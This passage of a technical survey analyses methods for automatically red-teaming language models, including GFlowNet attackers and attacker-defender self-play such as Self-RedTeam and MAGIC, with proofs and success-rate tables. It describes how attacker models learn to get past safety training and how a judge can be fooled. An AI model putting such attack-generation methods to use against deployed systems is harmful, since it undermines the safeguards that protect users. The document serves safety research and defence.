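Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, on 3,003 known toxic prompts. For each training example, the algorithm randomly either generates a new prompt or draws one from a replay buffer, which stores earlier prompts and their scores. It samples some of the new prompts at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. The defender answers each new prompt five times, and the average log score goes into the reward.

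This attacker found varied and successful prompts against GPT-2 and Dolly, but its success rate dropped sharply against defenders with safety training. Lee and colleagues suspect that toxic replies had become too rare to provide a steady signal. They also found it hard to balance the reward's two factors, toxicity and likelihood under the reference model. Giving toxicity more weight can produce gibberish that the judge wrongly scores as toxic, while giving the reference model more weight produces natural prompts that don't work. In one example, three prompts all came close to the maximum toxicity score, but the reference model gave the shortest a log-probability of −26 and the longer two −83 and −88. The target distribution therefore makes the short prompt at least about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as either of the others.

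Their remedy is to use the GFlowNet to collect attacks. During the first stage, they save every prompt whose toxicity score exceeds 0.7 and whose log-probability under the reference model exceeds −100. They then take the attacker as it was before GFlowNet training and fine-tune it on the saved prompts with supervised learning, which weights every prompt equally, whether its log-probability is −83 or −26.

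The table shows the average success rate over five runs for attackers trained against Gemma 2B. The last three columns show how often the same prompts succeeded against defenders that the attackers were not trained against.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with five examples | 18% | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
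| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 6% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 30% | 52% | 67% |

After the first stage, the GFlowNet did worse against Gemma than an untrained model with a few examples in its instructions. The second stage raised its success rate to 85%. The policy-gradient attacker had an even higher success rate against Gemma, but it wrote nearly the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed against both Llama models. The policy-gradient attacker optimized the judge's score with a KL penalty, while the GFlowNet's reward used the log score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

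The second, supervised stage can't work without good prompts to copy. Against Llama 2 7B, the GFlowNet stage collected 9,021 prompts above the thresholds and led to a final success rate of 63%, while novelty-seeking PPO collected none. The supervised stage also made the choice of $\beta$ less critical. When Lee and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, the first stage alone gave attacks that were either varied or effective, but adding the second gave attacks that were both across the whole range. The second stage took two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. When the defender changes, a tester can rescore the saved prompts against the new one and repeat only the second stage.

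The final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. With enough capacity and training, supervised learning would make it reproduce the collected prompts, which depend on the thresholds and on what the first stage found. The theory of trajectory balance therefore applies to the first-stage attacker but not to the final one, which produced the best results.

A GFlowNet also doesn't protect against a faulty judge, since it samples prompts that the judge mistakenly rewards in proportion to that reward. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to generate prompts that Llama 2 politely refused. The classifier gave four of these refusals toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less.

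### Why an unknown total makes training unstable

Suppose the attacker in the three-prompt example has already reached its target, but $Z_\theta$ is 3.2 instead of 1.6. The leftover term is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.48 on every prompt. Each update still lowers the probability of the prompt just sampled. If $Z_\theta$ were 0.8, the loss would also be 0.48, but each update would raise that probability.

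Averaged over the attacker's own samples, these pushes cancel, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x)\big] = 0$$

An error in $Z_\theta$ then adds noise to the gradient without changing its average direction. With prompts from a replay buffer, the error no longer averages out. If the buffer keeps supplying the first prompt while $Z_\theta$ is too low, that prompt's probability rises above its target of 56%.

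$Z_\theta$ learns from the same samples. Whitammer and colleagues point out that its updates behave like a running average of the gap between $\ln R(x)$ and $\ln\pi(x)$, and they found that giving $Z_\theta$ a higher learning rate than the rest of the model helped. The average settles quickly with three prompts, but with 10<sup>94</sup> the attacker samples only a tiny, constantly changing fraction of them. Even in a molecule-building task with only 10<sup>10</sup> combinations, Kwon and colleagues found that trajectory balance didn't converge when the estimate started at 0, but did when it started at 10.

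Larger language models provide further evidence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, examined the public training log of FlowRL, an earlier method in which a small network estimates a separate $Z$ for each problem. The size of the gradient exceeded a million at 55 of 421 steps, but never exceeded 6.2 with GRPO. The log came from another team's run, so some of the gap may reflect different settings. Liu, Xu and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, and average accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same (36.2%, against 35.6% with the network). The cancellation would produce this result when the model learns mainly from its own recent samples.

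The new method replaces the learned $Z$ with the average gap within each group of samples. FlowRL failed to converge when training attackers for multi-turn conversations, while the new method reached average success rates of 82.5% and 79.5% on two benchmarks of harmful requests. An existing attacker trained without a GFlowNet reached 80.1% and 75.0%. These figures support removing the learned $Z$, but they don't measure coverage.

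### Comparing prompts in pairs

Stable-GFlowNet, the method of Kwon and colleagues, removes $Z$ by comparing prompts with each other. Define the log error of a prompt as

$$f(x) = \ln\pi(x) - \ln R(x)$$

At the target, $f(x)$ equals $-\ln Z$ for every prompt. The attacker doesn't need to know this value, only to make $f$ the same everywhere. For two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the contrastive trajectory balance loss is

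$$L_{\text{pair}}(x_1,x_2) = \big(f(x_1) - f(x_2)\big)^2 = \left(\ln\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \ln\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

In the three-prompt example, the attacker at its target has $f = -0.47$ on every prompt, so the loss is zero for each pair.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper assumes that every prompt has a positive reward and that the attacker gives every prompt a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the average of this loss over two prompts drawn independently from the attacker is zero if and only if $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$ for all $x$.

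To prove it, expand the square. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have the same distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] - 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f)$$

The loss is twice the variance of the log error. If the attacker matches the target, $f$ is constant and the variance is zero. Conversely, if the variance is zero, $f$ equals some constant $C$ on every prompt, since by assumption the attacker can write every prompt. Then $\pi(x) = e^C R(x)$. The probabilities sum to 1, so $e^C Z = 1$ and $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$.

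The pairwise form requires almost no extra computation. Each training batch has 12 prompts, eight new and four from a replay buffer, and the algorithm reuses their 12 log-probabilities for every comparison.

### Ignoring differences that may be noise

Comparing two prompts also combines the noise in their two rewards. If one prompt scores 0.80 and another 0.78, a fresh set of replies might reverse the order. Kwon and colleagues therefore drop a pair from the loss unless its log rewards differ by more than a threshold $\sigma$, a step they call noisy gradient pruning. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the larger reward must be at least 1.65 times the smaller for the pair to be kept.

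Pruning could in principle change the target. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it removes the comparison between the prompts that score 0.9 and 0.6. If those were the only two prompts, the loss would be zero for every possible split between them. The third prompt prevents this because its reward of 0.1 is far enough from both for pruning to keep its comparisons with them. Zero loss then forces $f$ to be equal on the first and third prompts and on the second and third, so it is equal on all three.

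Proposition 4.2 generalizes this example using a graph with a point for every prompt and a link between any two prompts whose comparison remains after pruning. If the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two prompts, the pruned loss still has $R(x)/Z$ as its only solution with full support.

Kwon and colleagues argue by analogy with random graphs that the graph is probably connected, but this can be shown directly if the highest and lowest log rewards differ by more than $2\sigma$. The best and worst prompts are then linked, and every other prompt's log reward differs by more than $\sigma$ from at least one of theirs, so it is linked to that prompt. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best reward only has to be more than about 2.7 times the worst, which is surely true over the set of all prompts.

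Pruning can remove all the comparisons in a small batch. For example, if every prompt scores between 0.7 and 1, pruning at 0.5 leaves no training signal. This was rare in practice. Even at $\sigma=1$, pruning removed less than 30% of pairs, and every batch stayed connected. At $\sigma=7$, which disconnects the batches, the success rate hardly changed but the number of distinct attacks fell considerably. The remaining comparisons still separated good prompts from bad ones, but they no longer determined the proportions in which to sample them.

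### Filtering by the least likely words

The remaining part of the method keeps out gibberish without favouring whatever the reference model would write. It finds the $k$ tokens in a prompt that the reference model considers least likely and averages their log-probabilities:

$$M_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in K}\ln\pi_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $K$ is the set of those tokens. The prompt's reward is the judge's score, or zero if $M_k(x)$ is below a threshold $T$. Kwon and colleagues use $k=7$ and found the best balance between success and variety with $T$ near −10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 22,000 for the seven least likely tokens. This threshold allows a prompt to include a rare name but rejects a string of random tokens. With $T$ at −20 or below, the attacker found no successful prompts, the same result as without a filter.

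### Which changes produced the variety

The attacker and the defender were both versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama Guard was the judge. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three trials. As before, successful prompts with similar meanings count as one distinct attack.

| Attacker | Attack success | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% ± 3.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
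| PPO with curiosity rewards | 36.8% ± 5.6 | 4.0 ± 3.0 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 93.8% ± 4.4 | 17.7 ± 6.5 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% ± 2.9 | 134.0 ± 12.8 |

Stable-GFlowNet found about 116 more distinct attacks than the ordinary GFlowNet, a difference nine times the larger of their two standard deviations. It also found more under other ways of grouping the attacks, with 81 and 88 distinct attacks in one comparison, against 18 and 15 for the ordinary GFlowNet. Its success rate was 93.6% when a second judge, ShieldGemma, scored the prompts, so it had not simply exploited Llama Guard.

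The ordinary GFlowNet had collapsed in a way its theory doesn't predict. Its SelfBLEU was 0.98, and its prompts used a vocabulary of only about 78 words, compared with 1,521 for Stable-GFlowNet. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports the same pattern in 12 experiments in Turkish and English, where the attacks had high success rates but were very similar. The paper argues that the attacks' high toxicity makes up for their similarity, but a tester who wants coverage still needs varied attacks.

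Kwon and colleagues describe the ordinary GFlowNet as trajectory balance with a replay buffer, which matches the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method. The baselines don't include the second stage, even though it made the largest difference in the earlier experiments.

An ablation separates the choice of loss from the choice of readability constraint. It counts distinct attacks, without pruning.

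| Readability constraint | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Filter on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference probability with a threshold accounts for most of the improvement. This change alone raises the number of distinct attacks from 14 to at least 65 with ordinary trajectory balance, even though that method still has to learn $Z$. The pairwise loss then adds 41 more under the best filter. Pruning raises the count from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%.

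The benefit of pruning is less certain than these numbers suggest. Kwon and colleagues also tried a loss that compares each prompt's log error with the average of its batch, which produced 106 distinct attacks at a success rate of 91.4%. For a batch of $B$ prompts,

$$\sum_{i<j}(f_i-f_j)^2 = B\sum_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

so this loss and the unpruned pairwise loss are the same apart from a constant factor, which acts like a change in the learning rate. Their success rates nevertheless differ by 8.5 percentage points, almost as much as the gain credited to pruning. The 13 additional attacks are about one standard deviation in the main experiment. Pruning may well help, but it would take repeated runs of each variant to show it.

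Liu, Xu and colleagues also give a reason not to credit the pairwise loss alone. In their mathematics experiments, training with an earlier loss based on the same variance barely improved the model. Their own method succeeded with further safeguards, including a limit on the log error of any one sample. Removing that limit lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points.

Stable-GFlowNet's greater variety helped against defenders trained to refuse attacks. After Kwon and colleagues trained the defender to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's still succeeded. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's succeeded. The advantage was less clear against Llama 3.2 3B, which neither attacker had trained on. The ordinary GFlowNet succeeded more often there (32% versus 15%), but with only 6 distinct attacks, compared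 with 52 for Stable-GFlowNet.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 4.1 identifies the attacker with zero loss but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The obstacles to finding it are the same as for policy gradients. Liu, Xu and colleagues give the same warning about the corresponding result for their method.

A low loss doesn't even mean that the attacker is close to the target. Suppose the three-prompt attacker writes each of the weaker prompts once in a million attempts and the best one the rest of the time. Its average loss over its own samples is only 0.0006, compared with 1.8 for an attacker that picks evenly among the three. The loss is small because the attacker almost never writes the prompts whose probabilities it gets badly wrong. Full support rules out a loss of exactly zero here, but on a training curve 0.0006 would look the same as zero.

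The replay buffer is the main safeguard against this. As long as it holds one of the neglected prompts, that prompt keeps appearing in the comparisons, and its large error pushes its probability back up. Stable-GFlowNet's buffer is more useful here because it only admits prompts that differ enough in meaning from those already stored. The buffer can't help with attacks that the search has never found. Active Attacks, described in a later section, tries to reach those by changing the defender.

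The fluency filter also violates the theorem's assumption that rewards are positive, because its formula sets some to zero. The attacker gives every string some probability, so it could never match such a target. The published algorithm avoids the problem by setting the log reward of a rejected prompt to −300, a reward of about 10<sup>−130</sup>, and the theorem then applies to this slightly different target. For twenty-token prompts, the total reward of all rejected strings is at most 10<sup>−36</sup>, which is negligible, but it would eventually stop being negligible for much longer prompts.

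The high success rate doesn't show that training reached this target either. Sampling in proportion to the score still gives some probability to harmless prompts, which are very numerous. If attacks scored 0.9 and harmless prompts 0.01, an attacker at the target would succeed 92% of the time only if about one in nine of the prompts that pass the filter were an attack. The required share would be smaller if harmless prompts scored lower, but the success rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the attacker samples prompts in the right proportions.

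When researchers can compute the target distribution, they can check directly whether a sampler matches it. Kwon and colleagues did this on a grid of 256 squares with four peaks and noisy rewards. Trajectory balance largely missed one peak, while the pairwise loss covered all four fairly well. For molecules, Whitammer and colleagues measured the correlation between log reward and log-probability on examples the model had not seen in training. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1. The same test would work for prompts, since the attacker provides $\ln\pi(x)$ and the judge provides $R(x)$. It would reveal successful attacks that the attacker almost never generates.

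## Training attacker and defender as a game: what the equilibrium theorems prove

A GFlowNet attacker has a fixed target distribution only while the defender stays frozen. But developers look for attacks so they can repair the defender, and each repair changes which attacks earn a reward. Several methods therefore train the attacker and defender against each other and aim for a Nash equilibrium. Later sections describe three of them, AdvGame, AdvGRPO and GPT-Red's self-play. The theory behind this approach consists of two separate claims: that a defender at equilibrium is safe, and that training reaches an equilibrium.

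### The zero-sum game

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $r(x,y)$ be the defender's reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. It is negative if the response is unsafe, zero for a plain refusal and positive for a safe, useful answer. The attacker's reward is $-r(x,y)$. If the attacker writes prompts with distribution $\pi$ and the defender responds with distribution $D$, the defender's average reward is

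$$u(\pi,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

At a Nash equilibrium $(\pi^*,D^*)$, neither player can move this average in its own favor by changing alone. Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best response:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi,D) = \max_{D'} u(\pi,D') - \min_{\pi'} u(\pi',D)$$

It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

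For the bank's chatbot that can guard its PIN in only one of two languages, suppose the defender's payoff is −1 if the chatbot leaks the PIN and 0 if it refuses.

| Defender's reward | Chatbot guards English | Chatbot guards French |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in English | 0 | −1 |
| Attack in French | −1 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, where both sides pick a language at random with equal probability, the defender's average is −0.5 and the exploitability is zero.

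### Populations of attackers and defenders

The equilibrium in this example is a mixture, and one way to build a mixture is to keep old versions of both models. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this with the Gamified Red-teaming Solver in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*.

The solver starts with one attacker and one defender. It plays every attacker against every defender and enters the average payoffs in a table like the one above, with whole language models as the rows and columns. It then computes the equilibrium probabilities for that table. It uses PPO to train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn the same way. It adds the new models to the attacker and defender populations and repeats the cycle.

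Suppose the bank begins with an attacker that writes English and a chatbot that guards against English attacks. Training a new attacker against this chatbot produces one that writes French, and training a new defender against the French attacker produces one that guards against French attacks. The table now has all four entries, and at its equilibrium each side uses its two models equally often. If the bank had kept only the latest attacker and defender, they would have kept switching between English and French.

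### How good each trained response must be

Ma and colleagues claim that the solver converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their proof treats it as a form of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behavior. Leaving out noise, the attacker's strategy changes by

$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_t + \alpha_t\, b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the new response to the defender's current mixture and $\alpha_t$ is its weight. The defender follows the same rule. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, the strategy is simply the average of all the responses so far.

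The proof assumes that random errors in the updates average out and that $\alpha_t$ shrinks faster than $1/\log t$. The condition on $\alpha_t$ is incomplete because the weights must also add up to infinity, as they do for $1/t$. Weights of $1/t^2$ shrink fast enough, but if they start at $t=2$, the initial strategy keeps half its weight forever, because $\prod_{t\ge2}(1-1/t^2) = 1/2$.

The most demanding assumption concerns $b_t$. The fictitious play theorem that Ma and colleagues rely on allows each response to fall short of the best possible one by $\varepsilon_t$, but requires $\varepsilon_t$ to shrink to zero. They account for one source of error, a bonus for semantic diversity that they add to the payoff. If the bonus has weight $\tau_t$ and can vary by at most $F$, the response that maximizes payoff plus bonus loses at most $\tau_t F$ in payoff, which goes to zero as $\tau_t$ does.

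This calculation assumes that PPO finds the exact maximum. For a language model, PPO trains on a limited number of conversations and can fall short of the maximum, and the proof does not show that this shortfall goes to zero. A weaker guarantee still holds if every trained response comes within $\delta$ of the best. If the solver stops when neither new model improves on the current mixture, the best possible attacker and the best possible defender could each gain at most $\delta$, so exploitability is at most $2\delta$. But $\delta$ is unknown. If training never turns up the fact that the chatbot leaks in French, the solver stops with a chatbot that is protected only in English and reports an exploitability of 0 when the true value is 1.

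In the experiment, 3-billion-parameter models held three-round conversations, which a toxicity model scored. The measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. These values are in the toxicity model's units, which have no fixed scale, and are lower bounds on the true exploitability because they include only responses that training found. The success rate of attack prompts from an existing dataset fell from 52% to 1%, and about 10% of the trained attackers' prompts succeeded at the end.

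Training with populations of models did help. A model trained against a single frozen opponent easily beat that opponent but lost to models from the solver's populations. The result also depended on the toxicity model used as the judge. When that model was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, it overfitted, which made the game much less stable and mode collapse more severe.

### Theorem 1 of Self-RedTeam

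Convergence matters only if the equilibrium is worth reaching. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a safety property of the equilibrium itself. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. Theorem 1 states that if $(\pi^*,D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt $x$

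$$r(x, D^*(x)) \ge 0$$

which means that the response is safe. An unsafe response earns −1 and any safe one at least 0, including a refusal.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender $D^*$ gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker that always writes $x_0$ would give the defender an average reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker $\pi^*$ does at least as well against $D^*$ as any other attacker, so $u(\pi^*,D^*)$ must also be −1. But a defender that refuses everything earns at least 0 against any attacker, so the defender could gain by switching to constant refusal, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

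The result covers prompts that the attacker never writes at equilibrium, because the attacker could always start writing them. The two-language chatbot is unsafe at its equilibrium because the proof needs a defender that can always refuse, and that chatbot can't refuse in both languages.

Constant refusal also causes trouble in the game that Liu, Jiang and colleagues actually train on, because half of the seed prompts are benign and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of these. Further rewards encourage both roles to use the right output format and the attacker to keep the seed's intent. In an appendix, Liu, Jiang and colleagues reinterpret these additions as limits on the players' strategies and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the restricted game.

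One of those limits is that the defender must not refuse benign prompts, which rules out the defender that refuses everything. Repairing the proof then requires assuming that some permitted defender answers every benign prompt and never gives an unsafe response. Such a defender may exist, but it has to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones however the attacker words them, which is much of what makes safety training hard.

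The restriction on the attacker creates a similar gap. Suppose half its prompts have to be benign. The attacker can force an average of −1 on the other half by always writing $x_0$ there, but good answers to the benign prompts can bring the overall average up to 0, so the contradiction no longer arises.

### A defender that is usually safe

The notation $D^*(x)$ suggests one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses. Take a defender that answers a certain prompt well 90% of the time, for a reward of +1, and unsafely 10% of the time, for a reward of −1. Its expected reward is

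$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-1) = 0.8$$

For such a defender, the proof holds only for the expected reward. If the average reward on some prompt were negative, the attacker would always write that prompt, and the defender would do better to refuse. The theorem therefore guarantees a non-negative average reward on each prompt. An average of 0.8 meets this condition, but with these rewards, a defender that gave an unsafe response half the time would meet it too.

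Nash equilibrium rules out this behavior on prompts that the attacker actually writes, because the defender would raise its average by always giving the good answer. The defender gains nothing by improving on other prompts. Suppose the attacker has only two prompts. One asks for the PIN outright, and the best response is a refusal, worth 0. The other asks for help with an account, and the defender gives a useful answer 90% of the time and reveals the PIN 10% of the time.

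If the attacker always writes the first prompt and the chatbot always refuses it, the defender's average reward is 0. Switching to the second prompt would raise that average to 0.8, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The chatbot gains nothing by improving its response to the second prompt, because it never receives that prompt. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though a user who wrote the second prompt would get the PIN one time in ten.

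### A best response to every prompt

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap by treating red teaming as a sequential game in which the defender sees the prompt before it responds. They require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would write it:

$$D^*(\cdot\mid x) \in \arg\max_{D(\cdot\mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] \qquad \text{for every } x$$

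The attacker then chooses its best strategy against that defender. Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback response, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. It concludes that every response the defender gives with positive probability also has a reward of at least 0.

To prove this, let $M(x)$ be the highest reward that any response to $x$ can earn. The fallback ensures that $M(x)$ is at least 0. As with an attacker that only maximizes reward, the defender's average reward reaches $M(x)$ only if every response with positive probability earns exactly $M(x)$. A defender that sometimes earns less is therefore not playing a best response. For example, the defender with an average of 0.8 could earn 1 by always answering well.

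A language model gives almost every string some probability, so it can't meet the condition exactly, but an approximate version of the argument still holds. If the best response has a reward of 1, unsafe responses have a reward of −1, and the defender's average reward on a prompt is within $\varepsilon$ of 1, then at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of its responses are unsafe. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the bound is 10%.

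The proof doesn't use the attacker. It shows that a defender that responds as well as possible to every prompt is safe on every prompt, provided that a safe response always exists and the judge classifies safety correctly. This nearly restates the goal of safety training. The attacker's practical role is to find prompts on which the defender still falls short, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will find them all.

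### Why training can move away from the equilibrium

Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee reaching one. Wen and colleagues likewise call their training an approximation. A very simple game shows how training can fail. Let

$$f(x,y) = xy$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now two numbers. The first player changes $x$ to make $f$ smaller, and the second changes $y$ to make it larger. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, since neither player can change a product alone while the other number is zero.

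If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, it grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64, over 100 steps. Each player improves against the other's current position, but their combined step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so they spiral outwards around it.

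The average position does much better. Since $\eta y_t = x_t - x_{t+1}$, the values of $y$ add up to a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}$$

The same happens for $x$, with the opposite sign. Starting from $(1,0)$, the average position over 100 steps is about 0.26 from the equilibrium, while the latest position is 1.64 away. If the step size stays at 0.1, the average eventually spirals away too. Choosing $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ prevents this. After 10,000 steps, the latest position is still about 1.65 away, but the average is within 0.03.

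A more general argument explains why averages work in zero-sum games. Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar D$ be the strategies of picking one of the $T$ past attackers or defenders at random. Suppose that over the whole run, the attacker did almost as well as the best single attacker would have done against the same defenders, with an average shortfall of at most $\varepsilon_A$. Suppose the defender had a corresponding shortfall of at most $\varepsilon_D$. Then

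$$\max_D u(\bar\pi,D) - \varepsilon_D \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(\pi_t,D_t) \;\le\; \min_\pi u(\pi,\bar D) + \varepsilon_A$$

and rearranging the two ends gives

$$\mathcal{E}(\bar\pi,\bar D) \le \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_D$$

If both shortfalls shrink to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium even if the latest models never settle. In the bank example, a chatbot that keeps switching which language it guards averages out to the even mixture, but its latest version always leaves a language unguarded.

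To use this guarantee, a developer would have to keep the old defenders and pick one at random for each conversation, as the Gamified Red-teaming Solver's mixture requires. Averaging the networks' weights would not be equivalent. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both produce a single final defender, which the argument for averages doesn't cover.

Changing the updates can also keep the players in the $xy$ game from spiralling outwards. If they take turns instead of moving together, small steps keep them circling at a roughly constant distance from zero. Adding a penalty that pulls both players towards zero, as a stand-in for a KL penalty, can make them converge. With simultaneous updates, $\eta=0.1$ and a penalty of $0.05$ times the square of each player's number, the distance shrinks to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps. Zero happens to be the equilibrium of this game. In general, a KL penalty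 pulls both players towards their reference models, so they settle at the equilibrium of a different game.

### What Self-RedTeam found

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In each round, each model rewrites a seed prompt as the attacker and then responds to the rewritten prompt as the defender. It reasons before each turn, but the other role sees only the final text. The classifier WildGuard judges the outcome.

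Because the attacker and defender share one network, Liu, Jiang and colleagues normalize each role's rewards separately. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the defender wins 90% of the time, the defender's average reward is 0.8 and the attacker's is −0.8. Normalizing the two roles together would give an average of zero, and almost every attacker output would get a weight of −1 just because attackers usually lose. With separate averages and standard deviations, a failed attack gets a weight of only −0.33 and a rare successful one gets +3. The researchers call this step critical, but all six training setups they compare include it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

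Another drawback of sharing a network is that an update to one role can change the other, whereas Nash equilibrium considers what happens when one player changes alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write an attack about 25% of the time, apparently because it had picked up the defender's tendency to refuse. The Qwen attackers almost never refused.

The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but only about 4% more diverse than those of an untrained attacker. If the two comparisons are on the same scale, most of the 17.8% gap arose because the fixed-defender attacker's prompts became less diverse during training. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. One tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story, accounted for 86% of the fixed-defender attacker's prompts,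 while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues summarize such a distribution by computing its entropy $H$ in bits and reporting $2^H$, the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. This number was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without. But self-play does not guarantee variety by itself. When they removed the private reasoning, the self-play attacker was the least diverse of all.

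They tested the defenders on 14 safety benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attackers that adapt to the defender. The improvement of up to 95% is for plain harmful requests, where the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests were harder to stop. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B on WildJailbreak, which contains both disguised harmful requests and benign requests that look suspicious. "Chat examples" means that training also included ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, which AlpacaEval 2 measures.

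| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | Benign requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and chat examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

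Self-play clearly beats training on fixed attacks here, although it had 50% more training samples. With chat examples, its advantage was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (48.9% against 56.6%), and on two other tests of disguised attacks, self-play did no better than fixed attacks for that model. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 53% of the benign requests when private reasoning was left out, even though leaving it out looks harmless in the table.

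The defender won nearly 100% of the time on harmlessness during training, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues cite as a sign that it approached the safe region their theory predicts. Tests with attackers from outside the training run suggest otherwise. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a single prompt, still succeeded against the three trained Qwen models 11–19% of the time, down from 22–31%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, succeeded 62–80% of the time. The training game didn't include multi-turn conversations, but PAIR writes single prompts, as the trained attacker does, so its successes suggest that there were better attacks that training hadn't found.

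### What MAGIC found

Wen and colleagues use separate networks for the attacker and defender to avoid training one network on opposing objectives. Because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, they first fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then alternate GRPO training between the two networks, updating the defender for 15 steps with the attacker frozen, then the attacker for 15 steps with the defender frozen.

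Their reward gives the defender 1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one. It adds 0.5 if the defender chose correctly between refusing and answering, and subtracts 0.5 if not. A refusal therefore always earns at least 0.5, which satisfies the assumption of Theorem 3.2. But as the paper writes the reward, the correct choice depends on the seed prompt and not on the attacker's rewording. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question, the defender earns 0.5 for a helpful answer instead of 1.5 for refusing a harmful prompt, so the attacker can gain by dropping the attack. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a reward for keeping the seed's intent, but MAGIC has no such reward.

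The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B. AutoDAN-Turbo is another automated attacker that adapts to the defender.

| Test | Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
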